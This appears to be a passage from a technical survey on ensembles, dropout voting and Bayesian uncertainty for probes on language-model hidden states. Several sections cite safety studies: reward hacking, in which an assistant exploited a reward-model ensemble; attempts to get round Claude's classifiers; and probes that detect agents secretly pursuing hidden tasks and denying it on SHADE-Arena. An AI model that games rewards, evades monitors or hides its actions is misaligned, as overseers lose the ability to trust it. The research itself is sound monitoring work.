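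Disagreement can also fail to reveal labelling errors. Random mistakes increase the spread because different samples contain different mistakes, but systematic mistakes do not. Miyazato and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which answers were hallucinated. If such a judge regularly rejected correct answers with unusual wording, all the detectors would learn to reject them too, and so would agree.

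Resampled probes on one layer are also likely to err together when the hidden state itself is wrong, because they all take the same vector as input. If the language model has never learned the word "basketeer", no choice of training sample will let a probe recover its meaning from that vector.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for whole networks that replace engineering simulations. Ensemble members that arrive at highly correlated solutions have a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong. With probes, for example, if each logit is typically off by 1.0 and all the probes share 90% of that error's variance, the standard deviation of the logits across probes is only about 0.32.

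### Evidence from reward models

Reward models provide older but fairly close evidence on how much a shared network matters. They are language models fine-tuned to score texts by how much people would like them. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so they differ from probes on frozen hidden states. But reward models that start from the same pretrained network share most of what they have learned, as probes on one language model do.

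Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. All members started from the same pretrained model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Each had a new random final layer and its own resampled training data. When Gleave and Irving selected comparisons to label from a large pool, choosing those on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

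Researchers tested whether disagreement signals error in a setting where they knew the right probabilities. They trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train the ensembles. The rank correlation between the members' spread and the size of the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the training data made no significant difference compared with changing only the random initialization.

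Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because the size of any single error is partly luck. Suppose errors follow a Gaussian whose standard deviation the spread matches exactly, and this standard deviation typically varies between inputs by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The rank correlation would still be under 0.5. Some of the improvement with ensemble size is also expected from lower sampling noise, since a standard deviation estimated from three members is typically off by about 50%, and one from 42 members by about 11%. The correlation of 0.36 is therefore weak, but perhaps not as bad as it looks. The failure to choose useful comparisons also suggests that the spread is a weak signal of error, although Gleave and Irving concede that random choice may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarisation.

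They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, but did not test this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

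On familiar data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best. Two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues also took the summary that each reward model scored highest out of 64 and scored it with the other models. The highest score in a large set tends to be an overestimate, so the other models' scores should be lower.

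| Parameters | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, models with different pretraining scored the chosen summary 0.53 lower than the model that chose it did, while models with the same pretraining scored it 0.25 lower. Comparing scores between models that shared pretraining therefore exposed less than half as much overrating, and less than a third as much at the two smaller sizes.

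Reward models can share errors even when they are pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the reward from an ensemble of five such models, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. In other experiments, summaries doubled in length or left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not signal the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the outputs so far from the reward models' own training data that every member extrapolated in the same wrong way.

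This test is harsher than ordinary use of a probe, because the assistant was learning to exploit the reward models. Training a language model to satisfy an ensemble of probes creates similar pressure, but only monitoring the model with them does not. The reward models were also small by today's standards, and neither study shows how large the shared errors would be in a current model.

In another respect, probes may do worse than the reward models. Fine-tuning could change the weights in every layer of each reward model separately, while resampled probes on one layer share the same network beneath them. The closest a user can come to separate pretraining is to train a probe on the hidden states of a second language model, which requires a full pass of the same text through that model. This makes sense for judging whether a statement is true, but less sense for predicting whether the first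 model is about to make a mistake, because the second model's hidden states do not record what happened inside the first.

### Agreement that comes from averaging

Members can also agree because each is already an average. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, grouped independently trained networks into ensembles and measured disagreement between the ensembles. As the ensembles got larger, their averages converged and the disagreement vanished.

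Suppose single networks answer a yes/no question about an unfamiliar input with probabilities around 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then about 0.12 bits. If each ensemble member is instead the average of 16 such networks, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the epistemic part to about 0.007 bits. This drop occurs even though no network has learned anything new about the input, because comparing group averages misses the disagreement within each group.

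Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside wide networks because their layers average over many units. In his experiments on handwritten digits, networks with wider hidden layers disagreed less, although their accuracy barely changed. He accepts that other explanations may fit. If his hypothesis is right, wide MLP probes in an ensemble would disagree less than narrow ones without having any more information.

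The disagreement shrank much more than its ranking of inputs worsened. When Kirsch used disagreement to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC fell slowly as the groups of networks grew, and it rose slightly with the width of the digit networks. Users who change the design of their probes may therefore need a new threshold for "too much disagreement", because the old one may no longer flag anything.

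### How much a unanimous verdict is worth

When two probes give yes/no verdicts, their error rates and how often they disagree determine how reliable their agreement is. Suppose each probe is wrong on 20% of statements and they disagree on a share d of all statements. Exactly one probe is wrong in each disagreement, so both are wrong on 20% − d/2 of all statements.

| Probes disagree on | Both wrong on | Error rate where they disagree | Error rate where they agree |
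|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | – | 20% |
| 8% | 16% | 50% | 17% |
| 32% | 4% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The third row assumes that the two probes' errors are independent. In every row with disagreement, each probe is wrong on half of the disputed statements, so a dispute is a good reason to check. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the probes are right if disputes are rare. In the second row, the probes agree on 92% of statements but are wrong on 17% of those, hardly better than the 20% error rate of each probe alone.

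Disagreement is also less informative when one member is much weaker. If a probe with 90% accuracy is paired with one with 60% accuracy and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of statements. The better probe is right in 86% of these cases, so sending them all to a human would mostly waste time. Probe accuracy varies a great deal across layers and attention heads, so an ensemble across layers should use members of similar accuracy.

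Disagreement is most informative among about equally good probes when the likely cause of error varies between them, such as a small training set or a pattern that holds in only one layer. Agreement is misleading when all the probes share the cause of error, as when the language model itself is mistaken or the labels are biased. To find out which case applies, a user can measure the error rate among the probes' unanimous verdicts on labelled statements that none of them saw in training. The fair comparison is the error rate among an equal number of a single probe's most confident verdicts.

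## Does voting make a probe more accurate?

Dropout runs and separately trained probes both produce several classifications of the same statement, and the obvious way to combine them is a majority vote. A vote over dropout runs improves accuracy only if it beats the deterministic pass of the same probe, which takes less computation, while a vote over separate probes has to beat the best of those probes.

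### Where a vote of dropout runs ends up

When many coordinates each contribute a little to a linear probe's logit, the logits from dropout runs are spread almost symmetrically around the logit computed without dropout. More than half of them therefore have the same sign as that logit, so a majority vote over enough runs gives the same prediction as the probe without dropout.

In the earlier example, the deterministic logit is 0.5 and the standard deviation across runs is 0.83 at a dropout rate of 0.1. The logit is 0.6 standard deviations above zero, so 73% of runs are positive. The table shows how often a vote, or an average of the runs' logits, agrees with the deterministic pass. The last column applies if every statement is as noisy as this one and the deterministic pass is right 80% of the time.

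| Dropout runs | Vote agrees | Average logit agrees | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 87% | 91% | 72% |
| 21 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Voting raises accuracy from 64% to 80%, but only by removing noise that dropout added. Without dropout, the probe would have been 80% accurate from the start. Dropout would also lower a real probe's accuracy, but by less than in this example, because a real probe's wrong verdicts tend to lie closer to zero than its right ones, and dropout reverses the wrong ones more often.

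A study that compares a vote with a single noisy run will therefore show a gain even if voting is useless. This probably explains some of the gain in Holm and colleagues' test on news articles, where ten noisy passes beat a single one. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) has a better design because it runs the same image network once without dropout, once with dropout, and many times with dropout. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the noise, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of averaging.

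### When the majority overrules the deterministic pass

A vote gives the sign of the median logit across runs, while a linear probe's deterministic logit is the mean across runs. The median and mean can have opposite signs if the noise is skewed. Suppose one coordinate contributes −10 to the logit and a thousand small ones contribute +10.5 in total. The deterministic logit is +0.5, so the verdict is "yes".

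At a dropout rate of 0.1, the large coordinate survives in 90% of runs, and rescaling changes its contribution to −11.1. The small coordinates still add up to about 10.5, because rescaling makes up for the few that drop out, so the logit is about −0.6. In the other 10% of runs, the large coordinate is missing and the logit is about +10.5. The majority vote is therefore "no", by nine to one. Averaging the logits still gives +0.5, which means "yes", while averaging the probabilities gives 0.42, which means "no".

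In this example, the majority vote differs from the deterministic pass because dropout's rescaling inflates one coordinate by 11% in most runs. That is no reason to think the majority is more likely to be right. If the coordinate is close to the same large value for every input, centring it avoids the problem.

With unlimited votes, voting can reverse a linear probe's classification only if the logit is within one dropout standard deviation of zero, because the mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart. The variance formula for linear probes gives this standard deviation directly.

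An MLP probe can behave differently even without a dominant coordinate. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives +1 from one coordinate and −1 from another, and the probe's logit is twice the unit's output minus 0.5. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, the unit outputs zero and the logit is −0.5. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on the inputs, the four possible masks are equally likely. Three of them leave the unit at zero. The fourth keeps only the positive input, doubled to 2, and gives a logit of 3.5. The average logit is therefore +0.5 instead of −0.5, although three of the four masks still give a "no".

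The average shifts because a ReLU unit sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so noise in its input can raise its average output but never lower it. Averaging the runs of an MLP probe can therefore give a different verdict from the deterministic pass. Experiments are needed to show whether that verdict is better.

### How good the deterministic pass already is

The deterministic pass was designed as a substitute for averaging. Dropout trains a very large number of thinned networks that share weights, too many to run at test time. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) therefore proposed approximating their average by running the full network once with its weights scaled down. Most software now scales up the surviving units during training instead, for the same purpose.

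*Dropout* also tests the approximation against actual sampling and reports that the average of about 50 sampled networks matches the scaled-down network. In that test, averaging 50 runs would have taken 50 times as much computation for about the same result, and averaging fewer would have given a worse one. The test used whole networks, in which the noise passes through several nonlinear layers. The approximation should be at least as good for a linear probe, because it reproduces the probe's average logit exactly.

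Dropout at test time can also make a model much less accurate. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) compared MC dropout with ordinary inference in 19 whole transformer models. Ordinary inference was more accurate in 10 of them, and some of the losses from dropout were large. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to answer questions fell from 0.735 to 0.497. Such specialised models lost accuracy mostly on memory tasks and much less on reasoning. A probe on a stored hidden state avoids this particular loss because the language model itself runs without dropout.

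### A gain of 1.9 points from 20 passes

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) gives the clearest report of an improvement. Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a text encoder, to decide whether a response was faithful to a given source. This is again a whole network rather than a probe, since fine-tuning changed the encoder's own weights and dropout acted inside it. The training set had 21,000 examples and the test set 4,500, half of them hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request.

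| | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic pass | 91.3% | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Average of 20 dropout passes | 93.2% | 0.931 | 0.978 |
| Average of the two rows above | 92.0% | 0.921 | 0.979 |

The baseline is fair because both rows use the same trained weights and the first has dropout off, so the gain does not just recover accuracy lost to dropout noise. The gain is also too large to be luck in the choice of test examples. It is 1.9 points, or about 86 more correct answers. The two methods made about 390 and 305 errors. Even if they shared no errors, and so disagreed on about 700 responses, chance would typically produce a difference of only about √700 ≈ 26.

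Chundru and Biswas say that averaging reduces variance, but the deterministic pass has no variance from dropout to reduce, and the almost unchanged AUROC suggests another explanation. Half the test responses are hallucinations, so if F1 refers to the hallucinated class, the overall accuracy and F1 give a rough split of the errors. The deterministic pass would have raised about 250 false alarms and missed about 140 hallucinations, while the average of 20 passes would have raised about 120 and missed about 190.

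On these figures, dropout mostly made the detector less likely to call a response a hallucination. A user could get the same effect with one pass instead of 20 by raising the deterministic detector's threshold above 0.5. The user could choose the threshold on the 4,500 validation examples that Chundru and Biswas had already set aside. Chundru and Biswas did not report this comparison, but with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.978, there is little reason to expect a large difference between the two methods once both have well-chosen thresholds.

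Their reported accuracy of 0.940 and F1 of 0.960 for summaries are also inconsistent, because with equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated summaries, an accuracy of 0.940 allows an F1 of at most 0.943. When they retrained the detector on the full training set for a separate test, its F1 was 0.95 instead of 0.915, a difference twice as large as the gain from dropout. The gain may therefore be real for this detector but not recur after the detector is retrained.

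Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on probes. Such a test would take a probe trained with dropout on frozen hidden states and compare a vote over dropout passes, their average and the deterministic pass. All three would use the same weights, and the deterministic pass should be scored at both its usual threshold and one tuned on held-out data. If the vote and the deterministic pass disagreed on 3% of statements, the test would need about 2,400 labelled statements for an 80% chance of detecting a real accuracy gain of one percentage point.

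### Condorcet's arithmetic

Voting has a stronger case when the voters are separate probes, because they can make different mistakes. The classic argument is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If five probes are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

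*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to committees of models. Under the theorem's assumptions, a committee's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows if each member is right more than half the time.

Probes on the same language model are unlikely to meet the independence assumption, because they share training labels and often the hidden state itself. Suppose that on 80% of statements all five probes give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they err independently, each with 70% accuracy. The majority is then right in 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.837 = 73% of cases. Any two of these probes would disagree on only 8.4% of statements. Adding more such probes could not raise the majority's accuracy above 76%.

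Adding members can make a vote less accurate. Suppose that 60% of statements are easy, and each probe is right about them 90% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each probe is right about them only 40% of the time. The errors are otherwise independent. Each probe's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, as before.

| Members | Independent errors | One shared vote on 80% | Some statements misleading |
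|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| 21 | 97% | 75% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76% | 60% |

In the last column, five members do slightly better than one because the vote removes occasional errors on easy statements. With 21 members, the vote is less accurate than a single probe. It makes almost no errors on easy statements, but it gets nearly all the misleading statements wrong, whereas a single probe gets 40% of them right by chance. The theorem requires each member to be right more than half the time on each statement, which an average accuracy of 70% does not guarantee.

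The same arithmetic applies to dropout runs. Their masks are independent, but when the deterministic pass gets a statement wrong, most of the runs get it wrong too.

### Counting votes or averaging scores

A vote counts a probe with a logit of 0.1 the same as a probe with a logit of 5. Averaging takes their confidence into account, but averaging logits can give a different result from averaging probabilities.

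| Five logits | Majority vote | Average logit | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −2, −2 | yes, 3 to 2 | −0.68, no | 0.38, no |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −3 | yes, 4 to 1 | −0.12, no | 0.53, yes |

In the top row, three probes slightly favour "yes" and two predict "no" fairly confidently. If the probes' confidence is informative, "no" is the better answer, and averaging either logits or probabilities gives that answer. In the bottom row, one confident probe outweighs the other four when logits are averaged, which is a mistake if that probe is merely badly calibrated. Averaging probabilities limits its influence, because a probability cannot fall below zero however extreme the logit is.

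When members have similar accuracy and calibration, averaging their scores usually works better than voting. In the dropout example, an average of five logits agreed with the deterministic pass 91% of the time, while a vote of five agreed 87% of the time. For Gaussian noise that is large compared with the logit, a vote needs about 1.6 times as many members as an average to be equally reliable. A vote of five also has only six possible results, from no votes to five, so many statements tie when ranked. Voting is safer when one member's scores may be wildly off or when the members' scores are on different scales.

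For linear probes on one hidden state, averaging logits has a further property. The average of several weighted sums is itself a weighted sum:

average logit = w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the members' weights and constants. The whole ensemble is then a single linear probe, and the user can store w̄ and b̄ and discard the members. Averaging may find better weights than one training run did, but it cannot pick up any pattern that a linear probe would miss. If the members are bootstrap copies, their average weights should also be close to those of one probe trained on all the data, so there is little accuracy to gain. Members that read different layers or attention heads have more to offer each other.

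### Averaging across layers and attention heads

Miyazato and colleagues tested this with their hallucination detectors, which are linear probes on frozen hidden states and attention-head outputs. They compared the best single detector, chosen on validation data, with an average of up to ten. The table gives the AUROCs of both on two sets of questions about images.

| Questions and model | Best layer | Average of layers | Best head | Average of heads |
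|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.787 | 0.843 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.870 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.801 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.736 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.737 | 0.803 |

Averaging layers raised the AUROC by 0.010 on average, and by almost nothing on CRAG-MM. Averaging heads raised it by 0.040, but from a lower starting point, so the average of several heads (0.818 over the six rows) only roughly matched the best single layer (0.820). This makes sense, because the hidden state at a layer already combines the outputs of many heads.

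The gains for layers are also small compared with the noise. The test sets had only about 390 and 170 answers, and the AUROCs typically varied by 0.01 to 0.06 across five repetitions. Miyazato and colleagues normally combine the detectors with a final logistic regression, which did about as well as plain averaging. They did not test a majority vote, and they report AUROC instead of accuracy at a threshold. One need not improve when the other does. In a different comparison, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, could not establish a difference in AUROC between two error detectors on one dataset, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when a user could check only 5% of the answers.

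Compressing the hidden states before training was simpler than averaging layers and helped far more. Miyazato and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the training states vary most. For the best single layer, this raised the average AUROC over the six rows from 0.746 to 0.820. Averaging layers gained 0.019 without compression, about twice as much as with it. Uncompressed hidden states have more coordinates than there were training examples, so each probe's weights contain a lot of noise, and averaging cancels some of it. Compression removes more of this noise and needs only one probe.

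Averaging across layers also adds time that dropout runs in a probe do not. The detectors took well under a millisecond, but extracting hidden states from the layers and averaging them over all the generated tokens raised the time per question from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds. A more efficient program could probably reduce the added time.

### Reading the layers together

A user can join the hidden states of several layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it, instead of training a probe per layer and combining their predictions. The single probe can subtract one layer's hidden state from another's, which separately trained probes cannot do.

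Suppose a coordinate at one layer equals t + s, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is a feature of the writing style, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coordinate at another layer equals s alone. A probe on the first layer is right 84% of the time. A probe on the second learns a weight of about zero, because style does not predict truth, so adding its logit to the first probe's changes almost nothing. A joint probe on both layers can subtract the second coordinate from the first to recover t and classify every statement correctly.

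In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers used a joint probe of this kind to detect requests and answers about dangerous weapons. The probe was linear and read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and more succeeded whenever it read fewer. This is good evidence that different layers hold complementary information, but not that voting helps, since there was only one probe and one verdict.

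On five of the six combinations of question set and model that Miyazato and colleagues tested, a single probe on the joined hidden states of several layers did no better than an average of separate probes. On the sixth, it did only 0.002 better. The amount of training data may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. A joint probe has several times as many weights to fit, and Miyazato and colleagues had about 3,100 training examples for one question set and 1,400 for the other.

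Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Telling FIBS* to compare averages of per-layer probes with richer probes that read the layers together. They trained all the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant had said something it should have known was false. They then tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a second one. The probe has to pick out the agent's steps from the point where the agent starts the secret task.

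Their ensembles use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, with a linear or an MLP probe trained on each. Each probe outputs one probability from the hidden state after the assistant denies doing anything it was not asked to do, and another from the hidden state after it admits doing so. The ensemble averages the six differences between these probabilities. The richer probes take the same six layers together as input, over all the tokens of the last exchange.

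On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the average of six linear probes caught more of the secret steps than any other detector at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimi K3 was the exception, with AUROCs of 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.98 for both richer probes. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on a second set of tasks, BashArena. The richer probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 there however the researchers worded the question to the agent, while the two ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

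Averaging layers is only one possible explanation for the gap on Kimi K3. The richer probes also read more tokens and can represent more complicated patterns, and tuning may have played a part. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on another model, and these were not the best settings for the MLP probes on Kimi K3. On held-out training data, the chosen settings gave an average AUROC of 0.917 per layer, compared with 0.946 for the best settings they tried. The comparison is also between ensembles and richer probes, so it does not measure how much the ensembles gained over their own best layer.

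### Keeping the best of 100 seeds

Someone who has trained several nonlinear probes from different random starts can average them, as Gulati and Wunder do with five MLP probes on attention-head outputs. Another option is to keep only the probe that performs best on validation data.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept only the seed with the lowest validation loss. This loss is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. On test data, the chosen seed had a lower loss than the seed with the median validation loss, but typically by only 0.003 (the mean, raised by a few designs, was 0.008). Changing the design reduced the loss much more. With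 a median seed, the loss was 0.064 for a linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, a difference 13 times as large as the typical gain from choosing a seed.

The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen on the validation data. The test data was made different from the validation data to imitate real use, so the best seed on one was not reliably the best on the other. Selection keeps one probe and all of its mistakes, while a vote can cancel mistakes that only a minority of the probes make. We therefore can't infer from the small gain from selection how well a vote among the same 100 probes would have done. For a regularised linear probe, every seed leads to the same weights, so neither selecting nor voting across seeds makes a difference.

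### Members that work in different ways

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also combined their probe with a separate small language model by averaging the two classifiers' logits. The small model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text of the conversation and has no access to Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states. At the same refusal rate, substantially fewer attacks succeeded against the pair than against either classifier alone. Pairing the small model with an even smaller one that also read the text brought only a modest improvement.

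The correlations between their scores fit this pattern. On the attack data, the probe and the small model ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, although the researchers had trained all three on the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights of the average on the test data, which somewhat inflates every pair's results. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small model, so the choice of weights probably explains little of that pair's gain.

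## Can a probe's uncertainty be computed without sampling?

Dropout and ensembles use a small number of sampled predictions to approximate a distribution over a probe's weights. For a linear probe, a user can calculate such a distribution directly. The calculation needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates, that matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a laptop can invert it in seconds. For a language model with seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes the calculation infeasible. Researchers who want a Bayesian language model often restrict the calculation to the small matrices that a fine-tuning method called LoRA adds to the network. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even this is too much to do exactly, and describes two further layers of approximation.

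### The exact posterior for linear regression

The simplest case treats the label y as w·h plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² (which has nothing to do with the sigmoid). The prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of τ². If the rows of a matrix X are the training hidden states, the posterior over the weights is exactly Gaussian, with

covariance V = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ and mean μ = V Xᵀy/σ²

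For a new hidden state h, the prediction has mean μ·h and variance

hᵀVh + σ²

The term hᵀVh is the epistemic part, and it shrinks as the training data include more hidden states pointing in the direction of h. The term σ² is the aleatoric part.

For a fixed σ², V does not depend on the labels y. A user can therefore compute the epistemic part before labelling any statements, and use it to choose which ones to label. For the same reason, contradictory labels do not raise the epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the same for every input, so it cannot be used to identify which statements are fuzzy. The model's predictions can also fall below 0 or above 1, which makes it an awkward fit for yes/no labels.

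The same calculation can also be done in function space. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) distinguishes this view, which is a belief about the outputs w·h, from the weight-space view, which is a belief about w. In function space, a linear model with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs. The function that gives this covariance is called the kernel, and here it is τ² h·h′. The function-space form needs a matrix with one row per training example instead of one per coordinate, so 600 examples need only 360,000 entries.

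### The Laplace approximation for a logistic probe

Once the sigmoid comes in, the posterior is no longer Gaussian and has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Train as usual with L2 regularisation. The result is the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior, with τ² = 1/λ if the loss adds up the examples' log losses.
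2. Compute the curvature of the loss at that peak.
3. Use the inverse of the curvature as the covariance of the weights.

For a linear probe, this gives

V = (XᵀDX + I/τ²)⁻¹

where D is a diagonal matrix holding P_n(1 − P_n) for each training example. The logit for a new input then has mean w·h and variance hᵀVh. A common approximation turns these into one averaged probability:

σ( w·h / √(1 + π hᵀVh / 8) )

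No step requires random draws. Each new input takes about 16.8 million multiplications. That is about 80 times as many as 50 dropout passes of the same probe, but only a quarter of 1% of what a seven-billion-parameter model uses for one token.

Suppose a probe takes two coordinates as input and has no constant term, and its 40 training examples lie in groups of ten at (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Nine of the ten statements in each of the first two groups are true, and one of the ten in each of the others. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, training gives weights of 1.78 and 0, and the Laplace approximation gives them variances of 0.17 and 0.95. The 40 examples have therefore reduced the variance of the first weight by about 83% and that of the second by about 5%.

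| Input | Hidden state | Logit | Variance of the logit | Ordinary probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.78 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1.78 | 8.74 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| C | (4, 0) | 7.11 | 2.69 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Input B is far out in a direction that the training data barely cover, and its variance is about 50 times A's. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 would give A and B the same variance, 0.35, because the second weight is zero. A bootstrap ensemble would give B a variance of about 0.4.

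Almost all of B's variance comes from the prior, as with the unfamiliar coordinate in the earlier dropout example. A prior variance of 0.1 would cut B's variance from 8.74 to 0.95. Held-out data can help choose the prior variance, but only for the directions the data cover. The user has to assume that the same value suits the other directions.

The Gaussian can also be a poor fit. For a probe with one weight, one training example (h = 1, label "true") and a prior variance of 1, the Laplace approximation gives the weight a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90, close to the exact values of 0.41 and 0.91. With a prior variance of 100, it gives 3.4 and 4.9, but the exact values are 7.9 and 6.2. The label rules out large negative weights but not large positive ones, so the exact distribution has a long positive tail, which a symmetric curve centred on the peak misses. The same problem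 arises for probes with more coordinates than training examples, because some weight vector nearly always separates their training data perfectly. The approximation should be safer for these probes when the penalty is fairly strong.

An MLP probe has too many weights for the full calculation. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* also describes a last-layer version, which treats the earlier layers as fixed. In Azaria and Mitchell's architecture, that would leave 65 of about 1.09 million parameters uncertain. For a linear probe, the restriction fixes no additional parameters, because the earlier layers belong to the language model, which is already frozen.

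### Gaussian process probes

Wang and colleagues built a Bayesian probe with a different prior, a Beta(ε, ε) distribution over the probability that an input is positive. When ε is below 1, most of the distribution lies near 0 and 1, which suits concepts with clear labels. When ε is 1, every probability is equally plausible, and when ε is above 1, the distribution gathers around 0.5.

A positive example changes the distribution at that point to Beta(ε + s, ε), where s is the weight the user gives to one observation. A negative example adds s to the second parameter. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and s = 5 in their main experiments. With these values, the probability has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.46 before any data. After one positive and one negative example at the same point, the distribution is Beta(5.1, 5.1). The mean is still 0.5, now because the labels conflict, but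 the standard deviation falls to 0.15.

To carry this over to inputs the probe has not seen, they approximate the Beta distribution so that the logit becomes the difference of two Gaussian processes, which have an exact posterior. The kernel is a scaled cosine similarity:

k(h, h′) = v (h·h′ + 1) / √((|h|² + 1)(|h′|² + 1)), with v = log(1/ε + 1)

This is equivalent to applying a linear probe with Gaussian weights to a hidden state that has had a 1 appended and then been scaled to a fixed length. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the formulas give the following after a single positive example.

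| Cosine similarity to the example | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.57 |

The standard deviation here never rises above 2.2, its value before training, whereas in the Laplace approximation it grows without limit as the hidden state's norm increases. Only the hidden state's direction matters in this method (apart from the appended 1), so an input counts as unfamiliar if its hidden state points in a direction unlike those in the training data.

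One of the paper's demonstrations uses photographs and an image model called CoCa. Given one rabbit photo labelled positive, the probe assigned another rabbit photo a 0.96 probability of being positive. Adding a dog photo labelled negative lowered this to 0.60, because CoCa represents rabbits and dogs similarly. Adding a third example, a rabbit photo labelled negative, lowered it to 0.37.

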